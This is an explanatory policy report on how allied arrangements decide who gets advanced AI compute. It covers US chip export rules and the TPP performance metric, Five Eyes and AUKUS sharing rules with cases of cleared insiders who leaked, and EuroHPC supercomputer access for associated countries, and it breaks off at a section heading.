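# How allied compute-sharing arrangements define insiders, and whether the boundaries hold

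## What is shared and how a trusted user is defined

Compute-sharing arrangements are the laws, agreements and public programmes through which governments decide which countries, companies and people may use the chips and supercomputers that advanced AI needs. A data-centre company headquartered in Singapore with no Chinese owner passes the ownership test that the United States applies to chip buyers everywhere. Singapore's government is also discussing "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Yet *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported that a new US rule requires companies in Singapore to apply for licences to import AI chips.

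Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, whether a user owns the chips, rents capacity or receives a grant of machine time. An insider is a country, company or person allowed to use advanced compute on easier terms than others under an arrangement. The Singapore company is an insider if officials classify it by its ownership, but an ordinary applicant if they classify it by the location of its building.

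### Chips, rented time, public machines and models

The simplest thing to share is the chip itself. The buyer takes delivery of processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, and installs them in its own servers. It can then run any program on them or physically move them elsewhere. After delivery, the seller's influence depends on the law, the contract and the buyer's wish for further supplies.

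In remote access, a data-centre operator keeps the chips and rents out their use over a network. A customer in Shanghai, for example, can train a model on machines in Malaysia. The operator knows which account is using which machines and can close the account, but it cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded.

Time on a public supercomputer is technically much the same, but projects must apply for it. The operators allocate hours for a set period and a stated purpose, so the applicant's country, institution and research plan matter more than its budget. Europe's shared machines are the main example.

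A trained model is the result of computing that has already been done. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, which takes far fewer chips than training did. An owner who does not want to share the weights can instead offer hosted access, in which the model stays on the owner's servers and users send requests and receive answers.

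### The tests an insider must pass

The simplest test of a trusted user is location. US export rules sort countries into lettered groups, and Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries, includes China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces chip-export rules, can also single out countries that are under no embargo. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS judged to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means moving a lawfully exported item to a user or place that its licence or the rules do not allow. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

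The headquarters test classes a company by where it or its ultimate parent is based, regardless of where the chips are located. This prevents a Chinese company from getting around a pure location test by opening a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. BIS introduced the test for advanced chips in November 2023 and restated it in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS had to restate the test because exporters could not tell whether it still applied. In January 2025 BIS had moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later announced that it would not enforce that scheme's new requirements. The firm advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, wherever those customers operate.

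The location of a buyer's headquarters can also work in its favour. A company with a US headquarters or a US parent needs no licence for chips going to the five countries, provided that the exporter meets certain reporting requirements, so two data centres in Singapore can face different rules. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports of some advanced chips from the United States to users in China, but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for chips at its data centre in China than for the same chips at a subsidiary abroad.

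A trusted user can also be defined by approving a specific company in advance, rather than by a general category. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved to receive controlled items without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS extended this scheme to data centres from October 2024. The host country must assure the US government that the technology will be safe and secure, so a company cannot qualify on its own. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the 2025 version required both the owner and the operator of a data centre to obtain approval and attest to security measures. BIS also asked about their dealings with governments and armed forces in embargoed countries.

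Chip designers have their own list. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip is subject to the strictest controls unless an approved or authorised designer attests otherwise, or the factory or an approved packaging company attests that the transistor count is low enough. BIS narrowed these exceptions in November 2026 for designers from countries that need a licence.

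Treaty membership admits a whole country at once. An association agreement, for example, admits a non-EU country's researchers to EU research programmes on near-equal terms. AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, also rests on agreements between governments. One party to such an agreement cannot easily change the terms of entry alone, whereas BIS can change export rules by itself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it do so without prior notice or comment, and the November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, two months before the comment deadline.

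Under personal clearance, a government examines an individual's background and nationality before giving them access to particular information, so an engineer can be excluded from a project even if their employer and country are part of it. Clearance matters most in defence work and in Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Commercial rules can also restrict access by individuals, since US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed" export. For model weights, however, the Diffusion Rule relied on where the employer was headquartered instead of a check on the person. Perkins Coie notes that the rule waived the deemed-export control for permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or 18 favoured partners.

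### How US law reaches chips made abroad

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. US law applies to a shipment of H100s from Taiwan to Singapore even if the chips never enter the United States. The Export Administration Regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports (sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changing an item's user or use within one foreign country).

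Where the regulations require a licence, the seller applies to BIS and describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. BIS then decides under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. A licence exception lets the seller ship without applying if the transaction meets the stated conditions. One exception covers chips that companies send abroad for development, production or storage, provided the recipient is a private company and neither it nor its owner is in an embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists this exception among the few parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept.

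The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad. It applies if the chip is the direct product of specified US software or technology, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Chip designers depend heavily on American design software and chip factories on American equipment, so a chip can meet this condition without containing any American parts. The seller, whatever its nationality, then needs the same licence as an American exporter.

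For advanced chips, the rule formerly covered goods bound for China, Hong Kong, Macau and certain other destinations. BIS extended it to the whole world in January 2025 and, according to Morrison Foerster, kept that scope when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. Not every export the rule covers needs a licence. For example, a Taiwanese-made chip bound for a Norwegian company is subject to the regulations but may need no licence. The regulations still apply if the Norwegian company later sells the chip to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia, and that sale requires a licence.

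BIS once extended the same reasoning from chips to models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of certain advanced models, including models that foreign companies had trained on controlled chips. The November 2026 rule removed the category those controls depended on.

### Measuring compute

Rules that cap or exempt a quantity of compute need a unit, and in US law the unit is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it for each processing unit on a chip and adds the results together:

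TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so twice the MacTOPS usually equals the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The strictest category of control on data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. This density rule stops designers from avoiding the limit with small, dense chips that a buyer could install in larger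 numbers.

Data sheets can list higher speeds than the ones BIS counts. NVIDIA lists the SXM version of the H100, which is made for large servers, at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only speeds without sparsity, which are half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's documentation of its own H100 cluster. The calculation is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, or about 15,830. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. At 64 bits the chip performs only 67 trillion operations a second, which gives 4,288, below the 4,800 line. BIS counts the highest result, so the H100 is still above the line.

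The B200 is a newer chip. NVIDIA lists a set of eight at 72,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, without sparsity. That is 9,000 trillion per chip, and multiplying 9,000 by the 4 bits gives a TPP of 36,000. Preliminary figures for the B200's successor, Rubin, give a TPP of 140,000.

The totals 12 million, 26.9 million and 790 million TPP recur in US rules from 2025 and 2026. The table converts them into chips. Its last column shows how long the H100s would take, at their 16-bit peak, to perform 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie put that amount at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models as of January 2025.

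| Total TPP | H100s | B200s | Rubin chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 758 | 333 | 86 | 4.2 years |
| 26.9 million | about 1,700 | 747 | 192 | 1.9 years |
| 790 million | about 50,000 | about 22,000 | about 5,600 | 23 days |

Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so the true times are longer. The table also shows a weakness of any fixed total, since 12 million TPP covers about 95 eight-chip servers of H100s but only 11 of Rubin chips. TPP also doesn't measure everything that makes a chip useful. In January 2026, when BIS set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP for chips that could qualify for case-by-case review for China, it added a separate limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data.

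### Ways out of the group

Chips leave the trusted group when an approved buyer resells servers, perhaps through several companies and countries. Each handover may be a re-export or transfer for which nobody sought a licence.

An outsider can rent remote access to an insider's chips without receiving a shipment. Until November 2026, US law covered this far less clearly than it covered shipments of chips. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

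A thief can copy a model's weights like any other file. An outsider with only hosted access can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Counting TPP detects neither, because no chips change hands.

### Three meanings of control

When governments say they want to keep control of advanced compute, "control" covers three separate powers. One is the power to keep rivals out, which is usually a matter of degree. BIS's January 2026 policy let exporters apply to sell chips as capable as NVIDIA's H200 to China, but limited shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS gave up on complete exclusion because it was trying to preserve a lead.

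Another is the supplier's power over its own insiders. In the November rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. The warning is aimed at partners, since China already has the lowest status. Singapore responded within days, when Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how chips are used there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). The offer is good evidence of American leverage but weaker evidence that fewer chips will reach China, because that depends on what the checks find.

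The remaining power is the ability to see and stop dangerous uses, whoever the user is. Most of the insider tests add little to it. A company based in Texas passes the headquarters test whatever it trains. The January policy goes a little further: an applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and the recipient must screen its customers for unauthorised parties. Officials can still learn only who is renting the machines from a customer list, not what they are training. The operator of a data centre is better placed to find out. The owner of a hosted model is in a better position still, because it can examine requests as they arrive and refuse them. The owner can do neither once an outsider has a copy of the weights.

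## Intelligence and defence sharing in Five Eyes and AUKUS

Anyone who receives a secret document or a set of model weights can copy it, and the owner cannot get the copies back. The Five Eyes countries have faced this risk with their intelligence since the Second World War. They vet the people who read their secrets and expect each recipient to ask before passing anything on. Through AUKUS, three of them have applied a similar method to weapons and military technology.

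### From a wartime pact to Five Eyes

In March 1946 Britain and the United States signed an agreement, first called BRUSA and later UKUSA, on signals intelligence (intelligence drawn from intercepted communications). It is still the foundation of the two countries' cooperation in this field, according to the US National Security Agency's release *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

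The agreement covered six kinds of work on foreign communications, including intercepting messages, acquiring equipment, codebreaking and translation. The exchange was to be "unrestricted on all work undertaken" unless one party asked to exclude something and the other agreed. According to Lawfare's *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*, the partners exchange more than "end product", meaning intelligence that analysts have already interpreted. An insider therefore receives raw material as well as finished reports.

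Over the next ten years the two governments drafted appendices that also dealt with Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* calls "Second Parties". Every other country is a third party. The name Five Eyes comes from a marking on documents that only these five countries could read.

Five Eyes has no public membership test comparable to BIS's headquarters test, which companies can check by reading the regulations. Membership grew out of wartime codebreaking and Britain's ties with its dominions, and no sixth country has joined. Britain and the United States agreed not to tell third parties about the pact. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

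### How a secret moves between members

Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs classified information in the United States, a person needs a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know before reading classified files, so citizenship of a member country is not enough. For a clearance, investigators examine the person's finances, foreign ties, criminal record and past conduct. The need-to-know decision is narrower and depends on whether the person's current work requires a particular piece of information.

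Suppose an American agency writes a secret report on a shipping company and marks it "REL TO USA, FVEY", which allows its release to all five countries. A British analyst with a matching British clearance can read it if she works on that company, but a colleague with the same clearance who works on a different subject cannot. If the agency had marked it NOFORN, meaning no foreign nationals, neither of them could read it. Another marking, ORCON, lets the originating agency control further circulation even inside the US government.

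If the analyst wants to show the report to Germany, Britain must ask the American originator, because it has no right to pass on its copy. The originator can agree, refuse or write a version that hides the source. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* discusses a 1961 security agreement between Britain and the United States that gives a rare view of this "third party rule". The campaign group considers the rule an obstacle to oversight, since agencies can cite it to withhold foreign material from the bodies that supervise them.

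No technical barrier stops the British agency from sending the report to Berlin without American consent. It asks first because it wants to keep receiving American reports. Originator consent therefore depends on the supplier's power over its own insiders, and it works between governments that expect to deal with each other for decades. The threat of losing future reports matters much less to an individual who has already decided to leak.

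### The AUKUS exemption, step by step

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS in September 2021. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced military technology. Both depend on American arms-export law. The US State Department licenses exports of weapons and military know-how under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which are separate from BIS's controls on commercial and dual-use goods.

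Before AUKUS, the United States already had defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia, which came into force in 2012 and 2013. They exempted some arms transfers to "approved communities" of users in those countries from US export licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* warned that the treaties might not cover all the cooperation AUKUS envisaged.

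Congress then provided for a wider exemption in the defence authorisation act for 2024, on condition that both allies had export controls comparable to American ones. Australia tightened its law that year, making it an offence in many cases to pass listed defence technology to foreigners without a permit, with an exception for British and American recipients. The State Department certified both countries on 15 August 2024, according to Perkins Coie's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*. The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, and the department published the final version on 30 December 2025.

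An American company that wants to send drone parts to a firm in Adelaide must now check five conditions, which appear in the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025):

1. The transfer is to or within the territory of Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States.
2. The sender, the recipient and any broker are each a registered and eligible US company, a national government body of one of the three countries, or an authorised user.
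3. The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
4. The value stays below the level at which the department must notify Congress, and the deal does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.
5. The sender includes the required statement about the item's destination.

If the answers are all yes, the company can ship without a licence, although separate security rules still apply to classified items.

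An authorised user is a British or Australian company or other body that has signed the compliance terms and passed vetting by the governments. More than 700 had done so by the end of 2025, including some businesses not close to traditional arms manufacturing. Gelion, a battery-materials company, announced in *AUKUS approval strengthens defence market access* that its Australian subsidiary had joined. The department confirmed that the exemption does not cover a transaction if any participant is unapproved.

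The AUKUS governments also rely on each other's vetting of individuals. Under a related exemption, an Australian or British employee with a second nationality can receive classified items if any of the three governments has granted them a clearance equivalent to the US "secret" level or higher.

#### What stays outside

The Excluded Technology List holds back certain missile technology, classified cryptography, naval nuclear propulsion and some manufacturing know-how. The U.S. Department of State (2024) declined to publish a reason for each entry in its interim rule, saying that the law requires some exclusions and that others rest on policy assessments. Commenters on the draft persuaded the department to remove two entries on source code, which they said was necessary for joint development. That change matters for AI because software teams can do little joint work if only one of them has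 access to the code.

For three months the department checked licence requests for Australia and Britain against the list. It judged that about 18% were for items the exemption could not cover, and it processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. Companies that could already use the exemption had no need to apply for a licence, so these items' share of all trade may well be lower. On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers promised to narrow the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026).

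American control continues after delivery. A British company needs State Department authorisation to send an exempt item on to a country outside AUKUS, or to send equipment it made using American technical data or services received under the exemption. This requirement applies the principle of originator consent through export law, and it resembles the foreign direct product rule for chips.

One commenter on the rule asked the U.S. Department of State to let the country holding an item approve its re-export to NATO and Five Eyes partners. The department refused, but it did add a separate exemption for contractors who support the three countries' forces abroad. Items under that exemption can still move only among approved parties. The department also declined to add Canada to the AUKUS exemption, because Congress had written it for Australia and Britain only. Canada has an older exemption,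 limited to unclassified items. Membership of Five Eyes therefore does not entitle a country to AUKUS terms.

BIS had eased its own rules on 19 April 2024. Wiggin and Dana's *AUKUS Milestone Export License Requirements for Australia and the U.K. Significantly Eased* (2024) explains that Australia and Britain now need far fewer licences under the commercial and dual-use regulations. The change made little difference to AI chips, because most companies in the two countries already needed no licence for them. A Chinese-owned data centre in London still needs one under the headquarters test.

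### What the partners share in AI and computing

*AUKUS advanced capabilities*, from the Australian Department of Defence, lists autonomy and artificial intelligence as one of six fields, alongside quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare and hypersonics. The projects the governments have made public involve military equipment. At a trial in England in April 2023, for example, the three countries ran drones and ground vehicles together, exchanged AI models and retrained some of the models in flight. Pillar II's first "signature project", which ministers announced in May 2026, will develop payloads and supporting systems for undersea drones, with delivery from 2027.

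Britain and the United States have since begun work on an AI and autonomy partnership between the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). The two bodies are to develop systems that both countries' forces can use, including to protect sea lanes and airspace. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) noted that the government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects.

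Outside defence, the partners mainly share information about risks. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) reported that officials from all five countries warned in June 2026 that advanced AI would soon strengthen offensive hacking. Their security ministers met in Sydney two months later to discuss AI threats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* (2026). In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI safety institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will share information on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models and explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges.

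Classified clouds come closest to shared computing. They are data centres, cut off from the public internet, that commercial cloud companies build or run for secret government work. The CIA awarded contracts to five American cloud companies in 2020. Australia announced in 2024 that Amazon would build it a top-secret cloud for about A$2 billion. Andrew Shearer, then the head of Australia's Office of National Intelligence, had said the system would work with its American and British counterparts. Compatible clouds make it easier to exchange data and software, but each government still buys its own capacity.

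The public descriptions of AUKUS Pillar II and the newer AI partnerships do not mention a common pool of compute. They include no quota of time on American servers for a New Zealand agency, and no procedure for an Australian researcher to apply for one. A secret arrangement may exist, but on the public record, membership of Five Eyes or AUKUS brings intelligence, arms technology and joint projects, while access to chips depends on the ordinary export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule's 18 favoured partners included the four Five Eyes members besides the United States, but also Japan, Germany and other allies outside the group.

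Shared computing does not seem to be the next priority either. Shephard's *Five years on* names common payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare as Pillar II's likely priorities. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published in December 2026 by the Australian think tank ASPI, credited the pillar with important mechanisms for cooperation but argued that its reputation would depend on results.

### Nuclear secrets from 1946 to 1958

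In August 1946, five months after the UKUSA intelligence agreement, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. It barred the sharing of nuclear weapons information with any foreign country and made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, but few members of Congress knew about that agreement.

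Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958, the US Congress changed the law to let the US government share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" by itself. Only Britain met that requirement. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the day after the law changed, and in 2024 they agreed to remove its expiry date.

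The cut-off forced Britain to repeat expensive work but did not keep it from getting the bomb. Congress then gave access to Britain, the only ally that had shown it could build a bomb without American help. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and knew the main ideas. A country without advanced chips today may find it harder to do the same, because even if its researchers know how to train a large model, it also needs factories to make the processors.

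The episode also shows that a government can trust an ally with one subject and exclude it from another. AUKUS still has separate rules for nuclear technology. When a commenter objected that excluding naval propulsion from the arms exemption might defeat the purpose of the partnership, the U.S. Department of State replied that this technology must be transferred under a special agreement based on the Atomic Energy Act.

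### Cleared people who leaked

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with a communist past, became a British subject in 1942. British officials cleared him for secret work, and the Americans accepted their assurance when he joined the bomb project. At Los Alamos he passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, and he kept passing secrets after returning to Britain. He confessed in January 1950. The case damaged Britain's standing and helped to end talks on restoring nuclear cooperation.

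The United States stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain in 1946, too late to prevent Klaus Fuchs's most valuable disclosures. His case still supports the reasoning behind the cut-off, because a country that relies on an ally's security clearances is exposed to the ally's vetting mistakes. The AUKUS provision for dual nationals carries the same risk.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access to NSA systems in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of files, including many from GCHQ. A British official told a London court that files seized from one journalist's partner contained about 58,000 highly classified British documents. Britain's own vetting could not have prevented that loss, because an American contractor had copied the documents from American systems.

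Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a top-secret clearance for his work on an intelligence unit's computer networks. He posted secret documents to a group on Discord, a chat platform, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024. Air Force investigators found that some of his supervisors had known he was looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and had failed to report it properly.

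Snowden and Teixeira both had security clearances. The need-to-know rule should have kept them from much of what they leaked, but their computer systems let technical staff open far more than their work required. Five Eyes survived the leaks, which is evidence that its members value sharing intelligence more than they resent losing some of it, but not that they keep secrets well.

### From documents to chips

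Each additional reader adds to the chance of a leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every cleared person has one chance in 10,000 of leaking in a given year and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak among N people is then

1 − 0.9999^N

which comes to about 1% for 100 people and 63% for 10,000. The true rate is presumably much lower, since about four million people hold American clearances and this one would produce some 400 leakers a year. The arithmetic still explains why agencies keep their most sensitive projects small.

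The same method could protect model weights, at least while only one company holds them. A laboratory can limit how many employees can copy the weights, vet those employees and record each attempt to open the file. System administrators need the closest attention because they have the kind of access that Snowden had.

Commercial chips are a much harder case. A processor made in Taiwan may pass through a packaging plant, a server maker, a distributor, a freight company and a data-centre operator, which may then rent it to hundreds of customers. Under the AUKUS standard, every party to each controlled transfer would need approval. Enrolling some 700 British and Australian bodies took about 16 months, even though both countries already had long experience of American arms rules.

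Vetting is also less suited to chips than to secrets. It helps a government judge whether a person will keep a secret, but a chip does harm only when the wrong user runs something on it. A fully cleared technician in Kuala Lumpur could maintain a server honestly without knowing that the customer renting it was acting for a Chinese company. Diverted chips are easier to detect than stolen documents, however, because an inspector can notice that a server is missing from its rack, while a thief can copy a report and leave the original in place.

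### Whether to extend the model to advanced AI

One argument for extending Five Eyes cooperation to AI is that the five countries already have compatible clearances, secure networks and decades of practice in handling each other's secrets. Joint testing of dangerous AI capabilities needs all of these, because a detailed account of how a model helps with hacking would also help hackers. A small group of cleared evaluators could examine material that governments would never publish or give to a large international body.

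Originator consent could also work for models. The United States could let an allied agency run a model's weights on a classified cloud and forbid the agency to pass them on, as it does with intelligence reports. Even a small allocation of machine time on a shared secure system would be useful to New Zealand, which cannot match American spending on chips. This argument is strongest for defence and safety testing, where the users are few and already have security clearances. It does not extend easily to the companies and universities that use most AI.

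One reason is that clearances take months and need periodic review. One commenter told the U.S. Department of State that even enrolment as an authorised user was burdensome, slow and inconsistent between countries, and the governments have since simplified it. AI companies would face a further difficulty because many of their researchers come from China, India and other countries outside the group. A laboratory could lose some of its best people under a nationality rule strict enough to satisfy an intelligence agency.

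Five Eyes and AUKUS also leave out countries that the chip industry cannot do without. Taiwan makes the most advanced processors, South Korea makes much of their memory, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the processors' finest circuits. A compute-sharing group based on Five Eyes would therefore rely on outsiders for its hardware while trusting them less than members such as New Zealand. Governments are already discussing other groupings. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported on a proposed "trusted partners" scheme among the G7, which includes Japan, France, Germany and Italy but not Australia or New Zealand.

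An originator can also withdraw what it shares with allies. The United States cut back intelligence sharing with New Zealand in 1985 after its government refused entry to an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. In March 2025 it suspended intelligence support to Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. The Pentagon spent much of 2025 reviewing AUKUS before the three defence ministers declared that they would go "full steam ahead", in the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025). Washington has also restricted AI models directly, through export controls on Anthropic's most advanced one, as Berger (2026) reported in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*.

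Losing American support would hurt an ally more in computing than in intelligence. When the United States cut back intelligence sharing with New Zealand in 1985, New Zealand kept the reports it had already received. An ally that relied on rented American machines or hosted models could lose the use of them within a day. An ally worried about this would prefer to own the chips and hold the model weights, which are the forms of sharing that leave the United States with the least control.

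## European supercomputers and the association agreements that open them

Few European countries can afford a leading supercomputer alone. Since 2018 the EU and some of its neighbours have bought supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) and shared the machine time. Unlike Five Eyes and AUKUS, EuroHPC has a public procedure for requesting time on an ally's computers, and researchers in several non-EU countries can use it.

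By July 2026 EuroHPC had deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). JUPITER, in Germany, is the most powerful of them for AI. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts JUPITER's capacity at around 24,000 H100s, or about 380 million TPP.

### Who pays, who owns and who gets the time

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EU to contribute up to €4.12 billion to EuroHPC and requires the participating states to at least match what the EU spends. Just over half of the EU's money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for digital infrastructure, and most of the rest from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The source matters to outsiders because each programme has its own list of associated countries.

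Under its 2021 founding law, the EuroHPC joint undertaking owns the largest machines and pays up to half their cost. It co-owns mid-sized machines with the host country and pays up to 35%. A national computing centre runs each machine. The EU's share of computing time is proportional to its share of the cost, and the host country distributes the rest under its own rules. The EU paid for half of JUPITER, so its share is equivalent to 12,000 H100s, or at most about 105 million chip-hours a year.

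A researcher who wants some of the EU's share applies through an Access Call. Small allocations let a team test its code on the machine. For a larger one, the team submits a proposal describing the research, the software and the hours it needs, and outside experts review the proposal. Successful teams get a fixed number of hours for a fixed period and report on the results. Start-ups can use separate calls for AI companies, which offer access for anything from a short trial to large-scale training.

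Researchers pay nothing for this computing time. In return, they accept limits on what they can use it for, which a commercial cloud customer would not face. Most of the machines are primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector work and innovation by smaller companies.

### AI Factories and their antennas

An AI Factory combines a EuroHPC supercomputer with data, training and staff who help companies use it. There are 19 in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). The largest have up to 25,000 advanced processors, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) described as enough only for "middle-range AI models".

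Another 13 sites are "antennas", national support centres whose users work remotely on a partner factory's supercomputer. EuroHPC selected them in October 2025, seven in EU countries and six outside, including one each in Britain and Switzerland. Their combined budget was about €55 million, far less than the factories cost. ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026) reported that in April 2026 EuroHPC offered a further €25 million for a project to coordinate factories and antennas.

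AI Factory Antennas suit an arrangement with outsiders because the chips stay at the AI factory. If relations with a partner country broke down, the factory could close the accounts of that country's users.

### How a non-EU country gets in

Britain's entry took three steps, the first of which was an association agreement with Horizon Europe. Since the 2024 budget year, the agreement has covered the whole programme except the EIC Fund, which invests in start-ups. The EU (2026) later made transitional arrangements for that fund too.

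The second step was to join EuroHPC itself, because association only makes a country eligible to apply. Under the current rules, the applicant must accept EuroHPC's statutes in writing, give its reasons for joining and show how its national supercomputing strategy fits. The Governing Board, where the EU and the participating states vote, then weighs what the country would add. Britain joined in May 2024. The UK government's *Fresh UK-EU collaboration on AI to unlock new avenues for innovation* says membership gave British researchers free access to the supercomputers through the Horizon association.

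The third step recurs with every call because each sets its own eligibility rules. Britain had not joined the Digital Europe Programme when it entered EuroHPC, so it could not count on calls funded from that budget. The antenna call was open to Britain. In May 2025 the UK government invited public research organisations to compete for its backing to bid and offered up to £2.5 million, which the EU would match if the bid succeeded.

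Switzerland shows how far access can depend on wider politics. The EU treated it as a non-associated country from 2021, after the Swiss government broke off talks on a broader treaty, although Swiss scientists were no less trustworthy than before. Swiss researchers returned in stages, starting in March 2024 with some grants from the European Research Council. Switzerland is now associated to the whole of Horizon Europe, effective from the 2025 budget year.

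Canada has a narrower agreement, which from the 2024 budget year associates it only to Pillar II of Horizon Europe, covering global challenges and industrial competitiveness. Pillar II includes the EU's "institutionalised" partnerships, such as EuroHPC, so a Canadian university can join EuroHPC research projects funded through that pillar on near-equal terms. South Korea has had a similar agreement since 2025, and Japan has transitional access from 2026. EuroHPC membership requires only that a country be associated to Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, so Canada's partial association appears to be enough for it to apply.

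### Shutting out an associated country

Organisations in associated countries cannot always enter every call. The Horizon Europe regulation lets a work programme limit a call to organisations in the EU, or in the EU and named countries, to protect the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". The work programme can also restrict an organisation in an eligible country if an ineligible country controls it.

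The Commission tried to use this power at the start of the programme, in March 2021, when it circulated draft calls that would have kept organisations from Britain, Israel and Switzerland out of quantum computing and space projects, although all three countries expected to associate. Several member states and university groups objected. The final version opened most of the quantum work to the three countries on conditions and kept some of the space calls closed.

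An association agreement is therefore less secure than it appears, because the EU can close the most important calls without changing the treaty. The partner keeps its formal status but has few grounds for appeal, because it accepted the security clause when it associated. The 2021 dispute showed that this power is limited, since the Commission needs the support of member states whose researchers want to work with the excluded country.

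### The 2026 law on AI Gigafactories

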